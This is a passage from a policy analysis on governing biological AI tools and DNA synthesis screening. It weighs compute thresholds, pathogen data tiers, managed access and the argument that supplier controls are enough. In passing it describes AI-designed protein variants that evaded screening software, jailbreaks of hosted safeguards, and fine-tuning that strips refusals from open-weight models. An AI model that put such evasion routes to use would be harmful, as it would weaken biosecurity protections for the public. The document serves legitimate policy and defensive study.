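The threshold was also a poor measure of danger. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium), compared AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with RFdiffusion, an academic model that designs new ones. Designing a protein could create more hazards than predicting its shape, but RFdiffusion used less than a five-hundredth of AlphaFold 3's computation and fell far below the threshold.

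| Model | Main use | Training operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| ESM C, largest version | Describes proteins for other software | 2.37 × 10²³ | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures | 1.38 × 10²³ | Yes |
| ESM3, open version | Designs proteins | About 6.5 × 10²¹ (estimate) | No |
| RFdiffusion | Designs proteins | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | No |

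A threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion would also cover many harmless models. Rivera gives another reason to doubt computation as a measure. A small, simple model called GEMME ranked tenth of 72 on a public test of how well models predict the effects of mutations, ahead of some much larger ones.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no later federal rule requires similar reports from developers of biological models. The practical loss was small because so few models met the reporting threshold, but that number would probably have grown, and the government gave up its only routine source of information about these models.

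### How many models are worrying?

A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid these problems, but someone would have to assess the models. Halstead suggested that governments list dangerous capabilities and then search published research for signs that existing models have them, which would not require anyone to create a new hazard. Halstead also thought governments should keep the results confidential, because publishing them might draw attention to dangerous information.

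RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates advanced tools by their potential for misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About 14% of the highest-performing tools therefore had high misuse potential and were fully open source. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

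The 23% applies only to leading tools, and a high rating is a judgement about potential, not a measurement of uplift. A tool that could do little harm does not need safeguards, so the 3% would matter more if it covered only the high-risk group. For that group, the openness figure is more troubling, because safeguards on open models rarely last.

Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about the tools of drug companies, which already restrict access. Zakaria (2026) called for structured monitoring as well as safeguards in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. RAND has since begun a successor to the index, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological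 Tools*.

### Designation under EU law

The quickest remedy in Europe would be for the Commission to use its existing powers. It could read Article 3(63) broadly, declare a model such as ESM3 to be general-purpose and then designate it as posing systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term step, but they would also revise the guidelines so that a model can qualify as general-purpose by being general within one specialised field. Letting the Commission designate biological models whether or not they are general-purpose would be more robust, but it would require amending the Act, which takes far longer.

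Hopkins prefers guidance that covers all biological models to decisions about individual models. Case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent, and a dangerous model might be missed because nobody told the AI Office about it.

Designation suits a company that sells access to a large model much better than a university group that publishes its weights. The duty to protect a model against theft makes little sense once the weights are public. A group that faced the Act's duties before release might withhold its model, even if it would mostly help people who design medicines.

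Hopkins answers the worry about research by pointing out that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. This protects science but means the remedy covers fewer models. Many of the open tools that worry Guerra come from academia, and a broad research exemption would not change how they are governed.

The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list them. These controls would address the spread of models to other countries but not misuse inside the EU.

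### Tiered controls on pathogen data

A different approach is to control the models' training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unconnected.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
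| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses, with a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance, with a secure research environment |

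In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data instead of downloading it, and they can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking a trained model's weights out of the environment.

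The case for these controls rests on experiments that left data out of training. Without viral proteins in its training data, ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses, and a similar omission had a similar effect on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. But further training on the missing kind of data improved Evo 2's performance on such tasks, so leaving data out of an open model gives lasting protection only if the data are hard to obtain elsewhere. Data are a better place for a control than the final training run because laboratory measurements are expensive to produce and require expertise, while computing power and code are widely available.

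The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. Its value therefore depends on whether future models will need better data than what already exists. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will, because a virus's effects in a living body are hard to predict from its genes alone. But they acknowledge that some models already predict useful properties from sequences. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision.

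Scientists have a serious objection to restricting data, because those who develop vaccines and treatments often need the same data. Rivera notes that biological data are already scarce compared with the text available for training language models, and that restrictions would favour rich laboratories, which can generate their own. Privacy rules already hinder access to some data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and researchers have little chance of appeal.

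Several parts of the proposal are meant to limit this harm. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write narrow, objective rules to spare scientists arguments over vague standards. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Regulators would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and public money would help build secure environments that small laboratories could use. These measures would make the system fairer and faster, but also more expensive for the government. The rules would cover private as well as publicly funded science, and other countries with major laboratories would need similar ones because data cross borders easily.

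Rivera accepts controls on a narrow set of sensitive data and suggests a less burdensome way to run them. Users of the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic records, complete training and pass an examination once. They must still describe each new project, but they do not have to reapply for access.

### Managed access to the models

Managed access means a developer keeps the weights and lets approved users run the model on its servers. Rivera agrees that this has clear security advantages but considers it the wrong control for most current biological models.

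Critics of managed access object partly to its cost to universities, which would also have to decide which strangers to trust. Managed access also limits research, because scientists often need the weights to adapt a model to a particular task or combine it with other tools, and peer reviewers need to examine how it works. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, scientists complained in an open letter that even the reviewers had not seen the code. Users could submit only ten requests a day to the model.

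Restrictions can also encourage people to copy restricted tools. Researchers had already produced OpenFold, an open recreation of AlphaFold 2, and the letter's signatories warned of more such copies. General-purpose AI may make copying easier. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), advanced systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of restricted tools from public material.

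Rivera would first have the government and outside experts identify the capabilities that justify restrictions, then use the Energy Department's national laboratories to host any high-risk models that universities could not host themselves. This order is reasonable as long as the first step does not take years. A restriction has to come before a model's release but can be lifted later, so for the few models that might cross a dangerous threshold, a temporary restriction is much easier to correct than a mistaken release.

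### Conditions on research funding

Grant conditions can require that decision before release, and they reach many of the university groups that other remedies handle badly. A funder could require a team to explain what its model might be able to do, arrange a review of the team's plan, and pay for a secure service if the model needed one. Rivera recommends defining computational pathogen research narrowly and requiring review of it before the award and again before release. The July 2026 US research policy, by contrast, mostly leaves purely computational work alone.

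The definition has to be narrow because most university committees have few people who understand both pathogens and machine learning. Reviewers would also face pressure to approve valuable projects from their own institution.

Funding conditions apply only to developers that take public money. A company developed ESM3, so conditions on university grants would not have covered it unless the company also took public funding. In its advice to Congress, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) therefore recommended extending oversight of dual-use research to computational work and the private sector. It also called for a process to decide which sensitive US datasets should be available only through managed access.

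Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could issue the first version of the data rules through its grants if Congress does not act quickly. American rules on laboratory biosafety and human-subjects research also began as agency guidance. But decades after the NIH first wrote its biosafety guidelines, they still bind only institutions that accept its money. A temporary grant condition on pathogen data could leave private laboratories outside the rules for just as long.

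## Does control of synthesis and laboratories suffice?

Most biological AI models fall outside the rules on AI developers, so protection against their misuse depends mainly on DNA suppliers and laboratories. Some policy writers think governments should also rely on controls on suppliers and laboratories for general-purpose models, and should not place special duties on the companies that develop them.

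### The argument in six premises

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made this case in his newsletter in early 2024. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* calls AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target". Ball wanted governments to regulate exports of synthesis machines, make DNA screening mandatory, require data centres and automated laboratories to check who their customers are, and persuade other countries to do the same. His case, with points that others have added since, comes down to six premises:

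1. Causing harm with biology requires physical steps.
2. Rules can cover those steps.
3. The checks at those steps detect danger.
4. AI adds little that the checks would miss.
5. Safeguards on AI models do not hold.
6. Duties on model developers cost more than they save.

Ball accepted that his measures "do not eliminate all risk". If the checks stopped every attempt, however much an AI model had helped, the first three premises would be nearly enough. Because some attempts could get through, the argument also needs premises 4 to 6, which concern the models, to show that duties on developers would do little about the remaining risk. The more attempts the checks miss, the harder this is to show.

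Other supporters of sector rules claim less than Ball does. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes better DNA screening as a targeted response that "does not regulate ideas". This narrow scope is a good reason to adopt screening, but it does not show that a country with good screening can leave AI models unregulated.

### Does harm require physical steps?

The first premise is literally true, because a text file cannot infect anyone. Ball also made the stronger claim that the physical steps are hard, since making a weapon takes specialised equipment, know-how and a lot of experimentation. He noted that even AlphaFold did not remove the need for experiments. Knowing a protein's shape does not tell a scientist how it will behave among the millions of other proteins in a cell.

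Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, also said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful quantity of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. But he wanted society to act before further advances in AI make this easier and cheaper.

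There will always be a physical step, but it may not always be hard. Ball noted that language models had already run experiments through cloud laboratories, where scientists control automated equipment remotely, and he therefore wanted strong security at these facilities. If automation makes laboratory work easier, a supplier can still prevent harm by refusing a DNA order, but the difficulty of that work becomes a weaker argument against duties on models.

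Synthetic DNA is also only one physical route to a biological attack. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, objected that the November 2026 screening policy leaves other routes open, since scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Past attacks support her objection, since neither the Oregon poisonings of 1984 nor the anthrax letters of 2001 depended on synthetic DNA.

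Gronvall's objection is stronger against relying on DNA screening than on sector rules in general. The other routes are also physical, and other rules can cover some of them, such as controls on listed pathogens, which restrict who can obtain natural samples. But each route needs its own rule, and most of these rules are less developed than DNA screening. In February 2026, according to an article that Hopkins cites, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio evaluated more than 200 other physical control points and decided to concentrate even more on synthesis. By November it had also started a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories and materials such as live pathogens, according to Monrad and colleagues.

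### Can rules cover those steps?

The November policy binds buyers who receive federal life-science funding. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure measures research rather than orders, so it does not show how much of the risk the policy covers. Hopkins reports that drug companies and contract research firms are among the main buyers of synthetic DNA, and many of them are private.

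The figure also leaves out people who do no recognised research. A lone attacker without a grant has no federal money to lose, so the purchasing rule does not bind them. The policy protects against such buyers only if suppliers screen them voluntarily.

Competition discourages suppliers of synthetic DNA from screening orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, argues that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the business. He wants a federal mandate with audits and penalties. His company already screens, so a mandate would mostly raise costs for less careful competitors. He therefore has a commercial interest in the mandate, but his account of the incentives is plausible.

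The broadest call for a mandate came in an open letter of 3 June 2026 (text in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised it. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

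The signatories asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, and to make suppliers keep records. They wanted a law before the current session ended. They also suggested that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines so that the rules would not conflict.

The letter is good evidence that a law covering private buyers would have wide support, including from the companies that would have to comply, but it is not evidence that such a law would be enough. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed". They said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, so both Ball and someone who wants strict duties on models could sign the letter.

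A new law would not automatically secure the benchtop synthesizers that laboratories already own. Monrad and colleagues consider securing them necessary for their 2030 targets, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

NIST's uncertain budget is another weakness, even for buyers the policy clearly covers. If NIST cannot afford thorough tests, a supplier's place on the federal list will mean little more than the supplier's own assurance did under the 2024 framework.

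Sector rules of this kind also do nothing to stop a government's own secret weapons programme, because a state can make its own DNA. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers that possibility a larger threat than flaws in screening software, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. A state may also be able to train its own models, so this gap is not a strong argument for duties on AI companies.

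### Suppliers outside the United States

Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others may screen without saying so, and large companies fill far more orders than small ones, so the share of orders screened is probably well above one in ten. Still, Monrad and colleagues' target of more than 80% by 2030 would mean about 560 of 700 companies, or eight times as many as today if both figures count the same thing.

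Many suppliers do not screen because no national rule or guidance calls for it. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said the companies they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Cost is another obstacle.

China and India are large markets without national screening policies, according to Hopkins. But major Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's voluntary screening body, and attest that they follow its standards. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would allow fines of up to 5% of a supplier's worldwide annual revenue, but Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it only in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

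Hopkins argues that the United States could spread screening to other countries by making it a condition of selling to US customers, who buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Hopkins estimates that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of negotiating with China, since a Chinese company would comply to make sales, regardless of relations between the two governments.

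That estimate assumes a rule for the whole US market, whereas the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. Requiring companies to screen if they want to sell to American buyers will probably increase the number that do. But suppliers with no American customers would have no reason to change, and these are the suppliers a malicious buyer has most reason to look for.

Demanding standards could also discourage some suppliers from taking part. Zakaria and colleagues worry that a small company that has never screened an order will give up if the minimum requirement is the most advanced method available. They would start with basic sequence checks, simple customer checks and record-keeping, then raise the standard over time. NIST, by contrast, is under pressure to set demanding standards because they have to keep up with AI-designed sequences. A foreign supplier with only a few American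 customers might drop them rather than pay to comply.

### Do the checks detect danger?

Screening is meant to establish with high confidence that an order is safe, which *Beyond sequence similarity* calls a "rule-out" test. But the usual software checks for similarity, so it can rule out only known sequences of concern and their close variants.

A Microsoft-led team tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025). They used AI to design variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, then measured how often DNA suppliers' screening software flagged them. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong reports that one tool flagged only about 23%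 of the variants.

The team then developed fixes, and most of the software's suppliers issued updates. The average detection rate rose to 72%, and the updated tools flagged nearly all of the most hazardous designs.

The 23% figure is for one tool and the 72% figure is an average, so the difference between them does not measure the improvement exactly. Science News also reports that the updated tools missed about 3% of variants. This most likely refers to the designs with the best chance of working, since the researchers aimed their fixes at those.

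The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could not confirm which variants would have been harmful. Krasnogor thought many might be impossible or too difficult to produce in useful quantities. If so, the 23% figure overstates how serious the original failure was. The 3% figure has the same limitation, because it depends on predictions of which designs would work.

Real orders provide little evidence of how well suppliers' checks work. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, one of the study's authors, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That is reassuring about the threat so far, but it means that suppliers have to rely on tests to judge their checks. Zakaria and colleagues cite one test in which most suppliers shipped material that they should have questioned.

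The software will also need further updates. Monrad and colleagues warn that recent advances in AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without new fixes. They expect better methods to solve the problem, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. If that happens, they say they would be willing to give it lower priority, even though they have promoted it for years.

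### When a missed sequence means a missed customer

A supplier's check on the customer may not make up for a failure of the software. If the software sees nothing wrong, the supplier may never investigate the customer. The chance of stopping a dangerous order is then roughly:

P(stop) = d × k

Here d is the chance that the software flags the sequence, and k is the chance that the investigation then exposes the buyer. If k is 90%, the supplier stops about 65% of dangerous orders when d is 72%, and about 87% when d is 97%. These figures are only illustrations, because real orders would not resemble the study's test set.

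A supplier could instead investigate every customer thoroughly. In this example, that would stop 90% of dangerous orders, regardless of how many the software missed, but thousands of ordinary scientists would have to answer questions that few of them are asked now. A less burdensome compromise is to verify every customer's identity and ask the harder questions about intended use only when an order is flagged.

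The investigation is also less developed than the software. Edward You represented the FBI in the group that prepared the government's 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers. The group had to work out what people were ordering and with what intent. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that its expertise was stronger on the first question and that it did much less on the second. In hindsight, he would have included people who understand logistics and how companies deal with their customers.

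Gammack wants objective, auditable standards for deciding whether a customer is legitimate. A clever and well-connected insider might still satisfy any standard that legitimate scientists can meet.

### What function-based screening and shared records would change

Function-based screening, which predicts what a sequence does, could flag a dangerous sequence that looks unlike anything on a list. It could also clear harmless genes from listed pathogens, so it would delay fewer legitimate orders.

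These predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a regulator needs to know how often. Hopkins warns that without reliable ways to measure what screening tools can detect, mandates could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value". She is encouraged by NIST's work on such measures and expects standards based on function to last longer than lists. But the missing guidance that Ram complained about in October suggests that the agencies may lag behind the science.

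Records help when a prediction fails. The signatories of the June letter want suppliers to keep order and sequence data so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check. They also expect traceability to deter misuse, but it would do less to deter someone who did not care about getting caught. Investigators also might not start looking until after an attack.

Suppliers could prevent more harm if, before an attack, they shared what they learn. Zakaria and colleagues suggest legally protected channels through which companies could exchange anonymised data on rejected sequences and attempts to get around the checks. A company could then improve its software before encountering the same problem itself. But anonymised data would not identify particular buyers, so someone would also have to report names to the authorities.

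The November policy provides for such reports within the United States, but no equivalent arrangement covers all the countries where a buyer could place an order. Hopkins thinks mistrust between the United States and China can prevent companies from sharing information about suspicious customers across borders. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass warnings to law enforcement, which they see as increasingly important alongside refusals and limits on access.

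### Can biosecurity agencies handle AI?

Premises 2 and 3 assume that agencies can keep their rules up to date as AI improves. But US agencies' powers over DNA purchases and research grants do not cover the release of an AI model.

Suppose NIST discovers that a new model can design dangerous sequences that verified screeners miss. NIST could change the screening algorithm, and suppliers that wanted to stay on the federal list would presumably have to use the new version. But neither NIST nor HHS could use the screening policy to make the developer delay the model or add a safeguard. Until NIST had found and tested a fix, the government would depend on the developer's cooperation.

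The July research policy has a similar limit. According to Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that it would hold "researchers, institutions and funders" accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. That list does not include AI developers. The Senate screening bill proposes a review of biosecurity powers that could identify this gap, but Congress would then have to decide whether to fill it.

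Ball thinks existing regulators can handle AI in many fields. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, could require medical devices to use only AI models that meet certain standards. This works because a company needs permission to sell a medical device. Someone who secretly asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen does not seek a regulator's permission, and Ball accepts that such standards would do little against biological attacks. He relies instead on controls over materials and equipment.

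The agencies may also lack the staff to do what the law already allows. Hopkins reports that workforce and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work at HHS, which must now maintain the list of approved suppliers. The Commerce Department has a technical advantage because it houses both NIST and CAISI, the office that tests AI models. If CAISI found a model that could defeat screening, it could warn the people who write the screening standards. But CAISI needs developers' consent to test models, so it might learn of such a model only after its release.

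### Which premises stand

Premise 1 holds if it means that some physical step is necessary, but not if it means that everyone must buy synthetic DNA or that laboratory work will always be too hard for novices. Relying on it requires controls on other materials and automated laboratories as well as DNA suppliers.

Rules could make Premise 2 true, but current rules do not. The premise would be much stronger if Congress extended the rules to private buyers, NIST received enough money to test screeners properly, and laboratories replaced or secured their older machines. Even then, it would depend on suppliers in countries where US law has little influence.

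Premise 3 holds well for known threats and close variants, but for AI-designed sequences it holds only if suppliers keep updating their software and independent testers keep checking it. The fixes in the Microsoft-led study helped a great deal, which is encouraging, but the researchers had found the weakness themselves and could work on it before anyone was known to have exploited it.

The condition on premise 3 makes it hard to separate screening from the models. Anyone who updates the screening software needs to know what new models can do, preferably before malicious users find out. If a country relied on sector rules alone, that information would come only from developers who chose to share it, or from tests that began after release.

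## Do duties on AI models add protection?

DNA screening and laboratory rules leave some risk, so Ball's case against extra duties on model developers depends on his last three premises: AI adds little risk that these checks would miss, safeguards on models fail, and the burden of duties on developers outweighs the benefit.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of premise 4, a trial held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic,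 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. Participants were taught safety rules but no other laboratory skills.

Only 4 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 people with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that either group had an advantage.

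On smaller measures, the group with models usually did better. In it, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

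The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to do so. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The result is more useful as evidence against a very large effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, so they overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help. One of the trial's organisers wrote for METR (2026) that several people had since lowered their risk estimates somewhat.

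It is harder to say what the trial implies for later models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who know how to question a model might gain more, and so might novices using a newer model that makes fewer mistakes. In some ways, the trial was also easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

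### Computer tasks and skilled users

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

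Specialist knowledge tests point the same way. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. The participants in Cambridge, however, also had to recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one by hand. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far is mainly in digital tasks. Even there, the evidence is mixed. They cite earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND that found no statistically significant benefit from models in planning an attack. But according to a more recent analysis they also cite, researchers overstate the importance of unwritten laboratory knowledge.

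There is less evidence on skilled users, but it is more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September judgment, noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced its newest automated test for this threshold in May.

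These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and no published laboratory trial supports them. Anthropic has some interest in making its models sound powerful, but also a strong interest in not scaring off customers. The concern behind these judgements also led it to restrict biology questions on its new public model. The statement deserves some weight, but it does not show how large the uplift is or which steps it affects.

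Sceptics can point to the 2025 finding by the National Academies committee that biological AI tools do not necessarily make production easier. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology is "neither so dire nor so utopian". Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, said in a June 2026 interview quoted by the Congressional Research Service that she was "not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea".

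Doudna's point counts against fears about novel weapons more than fears about known ones, because copying a known pathogen takes competence but no new ideas. There is also some evidence against her point. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, in a project with a biosecurity start-up on a harmless system, found a new way to make a common laboratory technique 79 times as efficient. OpenAI ran the project with its partner and chose what to publish, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. The committee's report is older than all these models and dealt mainly with specialised biological tools.

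### Help that a DNA supplier cannot see

Premise 4 concerns what the physical checks would miss, so the kind of help a model gives matters as well as the amount. A DNA supplier sees a sequence, a customer and perhaps an explanation for the order. Most of a chatbot's help to a biologist comes before or after the order.

| Help from a model | Could a DNA supplier notice? | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
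| Designing a sequence | Yes, if the user orders it and the software flags it | The model's developer |
| Choosing a project or drafting a grant proposal | No | The developer; a research funder, if the user applies |
| Explaining techniques and failed experiments | No | The developer; colleagues in the laboratory |
| Advising on work with natural samples | No | The developer; authorities that control listed pathogens |
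| Planning how to use a finished agent | No | The developer; police or intelligence services |

The developer appears in every row, but only if the user works with a model on the developer's own servers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. The company blocked the request, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. A funder would have read the proposal later, once it was finished. But US funding rules probably would not have applied, because the scientists in Anthropic's cases had got round controls on users in blocked regions. The researcher may well have had a legitimate purpose, and DNA suppliers often have to assume the same of their customers.

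If a project depends on a DNA order, the supplier can stop it by refusing the order, even without seeing all the laboratory help the project has received. Unseen help matters when a project needs no synthetic DNA or when a supplier fills the order.

Even a modest boost from AI in the laboratory can be hard for suppliers to offset by stopping more dangerous orders. In the earlier example, the supplier stops about 87% of them. If AI help made the other 13% of projects 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the supplier would have to stop about 91% of dangerous orders to return the risk to its earlier level. Better software alone could not achieve this, because the customer check in that example exposed only 90% of the buyers it investigated. The figure of 1.4 comes from novices doing harmless tasks, so the true effect on an attack could be smaller or larger.

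Premise 4 was a reasonable reading of the evidence on novices in mid-2025. It is much weaker for skilled people using 2026 models, because they already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

### Safeguards on hosted models

Premise 5 is partly right about hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, because determined people do get past the safeguards, as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The reward makes sense only if the company thinks such a method may exist.

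Slowing attackers down still helps on a hosted model because the developer can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. KEYT reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. Outsiders cannot tell how many others the company missed, and they cannot easily judge the ones it found. Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or agents involved, partly because it was unsure what the scientists intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

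The cases are limited evidence about the newest safeguards because, according to WDBO, the biological ones involved older models, whose safeguards aimed mostly to keep novices from recreating known threats. Anthropic said those models were well below the capability needed to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The absence of biological cases involving newer models could mean that stronger safeguards work, or that the people who get past them are harder to detect.

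Safeguards on AI models sometimes fail, as DNA screening does, so occasional failure is not a good reason for supporters of sector rules to dismiss them. A safeguard that stopped half the attempts that would otherwise succeed would halve the remaining risk, whether it was in a chatbot or a supplier's ordering system. The two would also fail for different reasons, so someone who tricked a chatbot could still fail a supplier's customer check.

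### Open-weight models across borders

Premise 5 is much stronger for open-weight models, because refusals are trained into the parameters that users download, and further training can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce against users the developer doesn't know.

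National laws are also weaker here because they can do little to control a foreign developer that posts weights online or a resident who runs them at home. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. If foreign open-weight models soon match the best hosted ones, a national law adds protection for only a limited time.

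The length of that period depends on how far open models lag behind. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. They thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek had since narrowed the gap, while Meta's latest open models had fallen short of expectations. The estimate is old and not specific to biology, so the present lag could well lie outside that range.

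If open models lag by 5 to 22 months, one as capable as Mythos 5, the model behind Anthropic's warning of June 2026, would appear between November 2026 and April 2028. The new US rules on buying DNA take full effect in October 2027, so such a model could first become available for anyone to download between almost a year before that date and about six months after it.

Duties on models and sector rules therefore support each other, even if the duties become somewhat less effective over time. The delay from these duties gives NIST more time to test screening software, laboratories to replace old synthesizers, and health agencies to prepare. A government would gain much less from a year's delay if none of this work were done.

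Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that a model keeps, at least in part, after release. Further training can undo some of the filtering, but even after training on data from 110 viruses that infect people, Evo 2 gained only modest ability at the task researchers tested. Filtering was less effective for ESM3, and testers often got the model to reproduce known hazardous proteins.

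Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, or alter the weights to make further training less effective. Chan and colleagues report that removal can lower a general-purpose model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge without much damage to its other abilities, but a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. People who understood how one biological model's weights were protected recovered some of its restricted abilities. These methods make misuse harder for a novice but are unlikely to stop a group with the missing data and the skill to train a model.

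### What the duties cost

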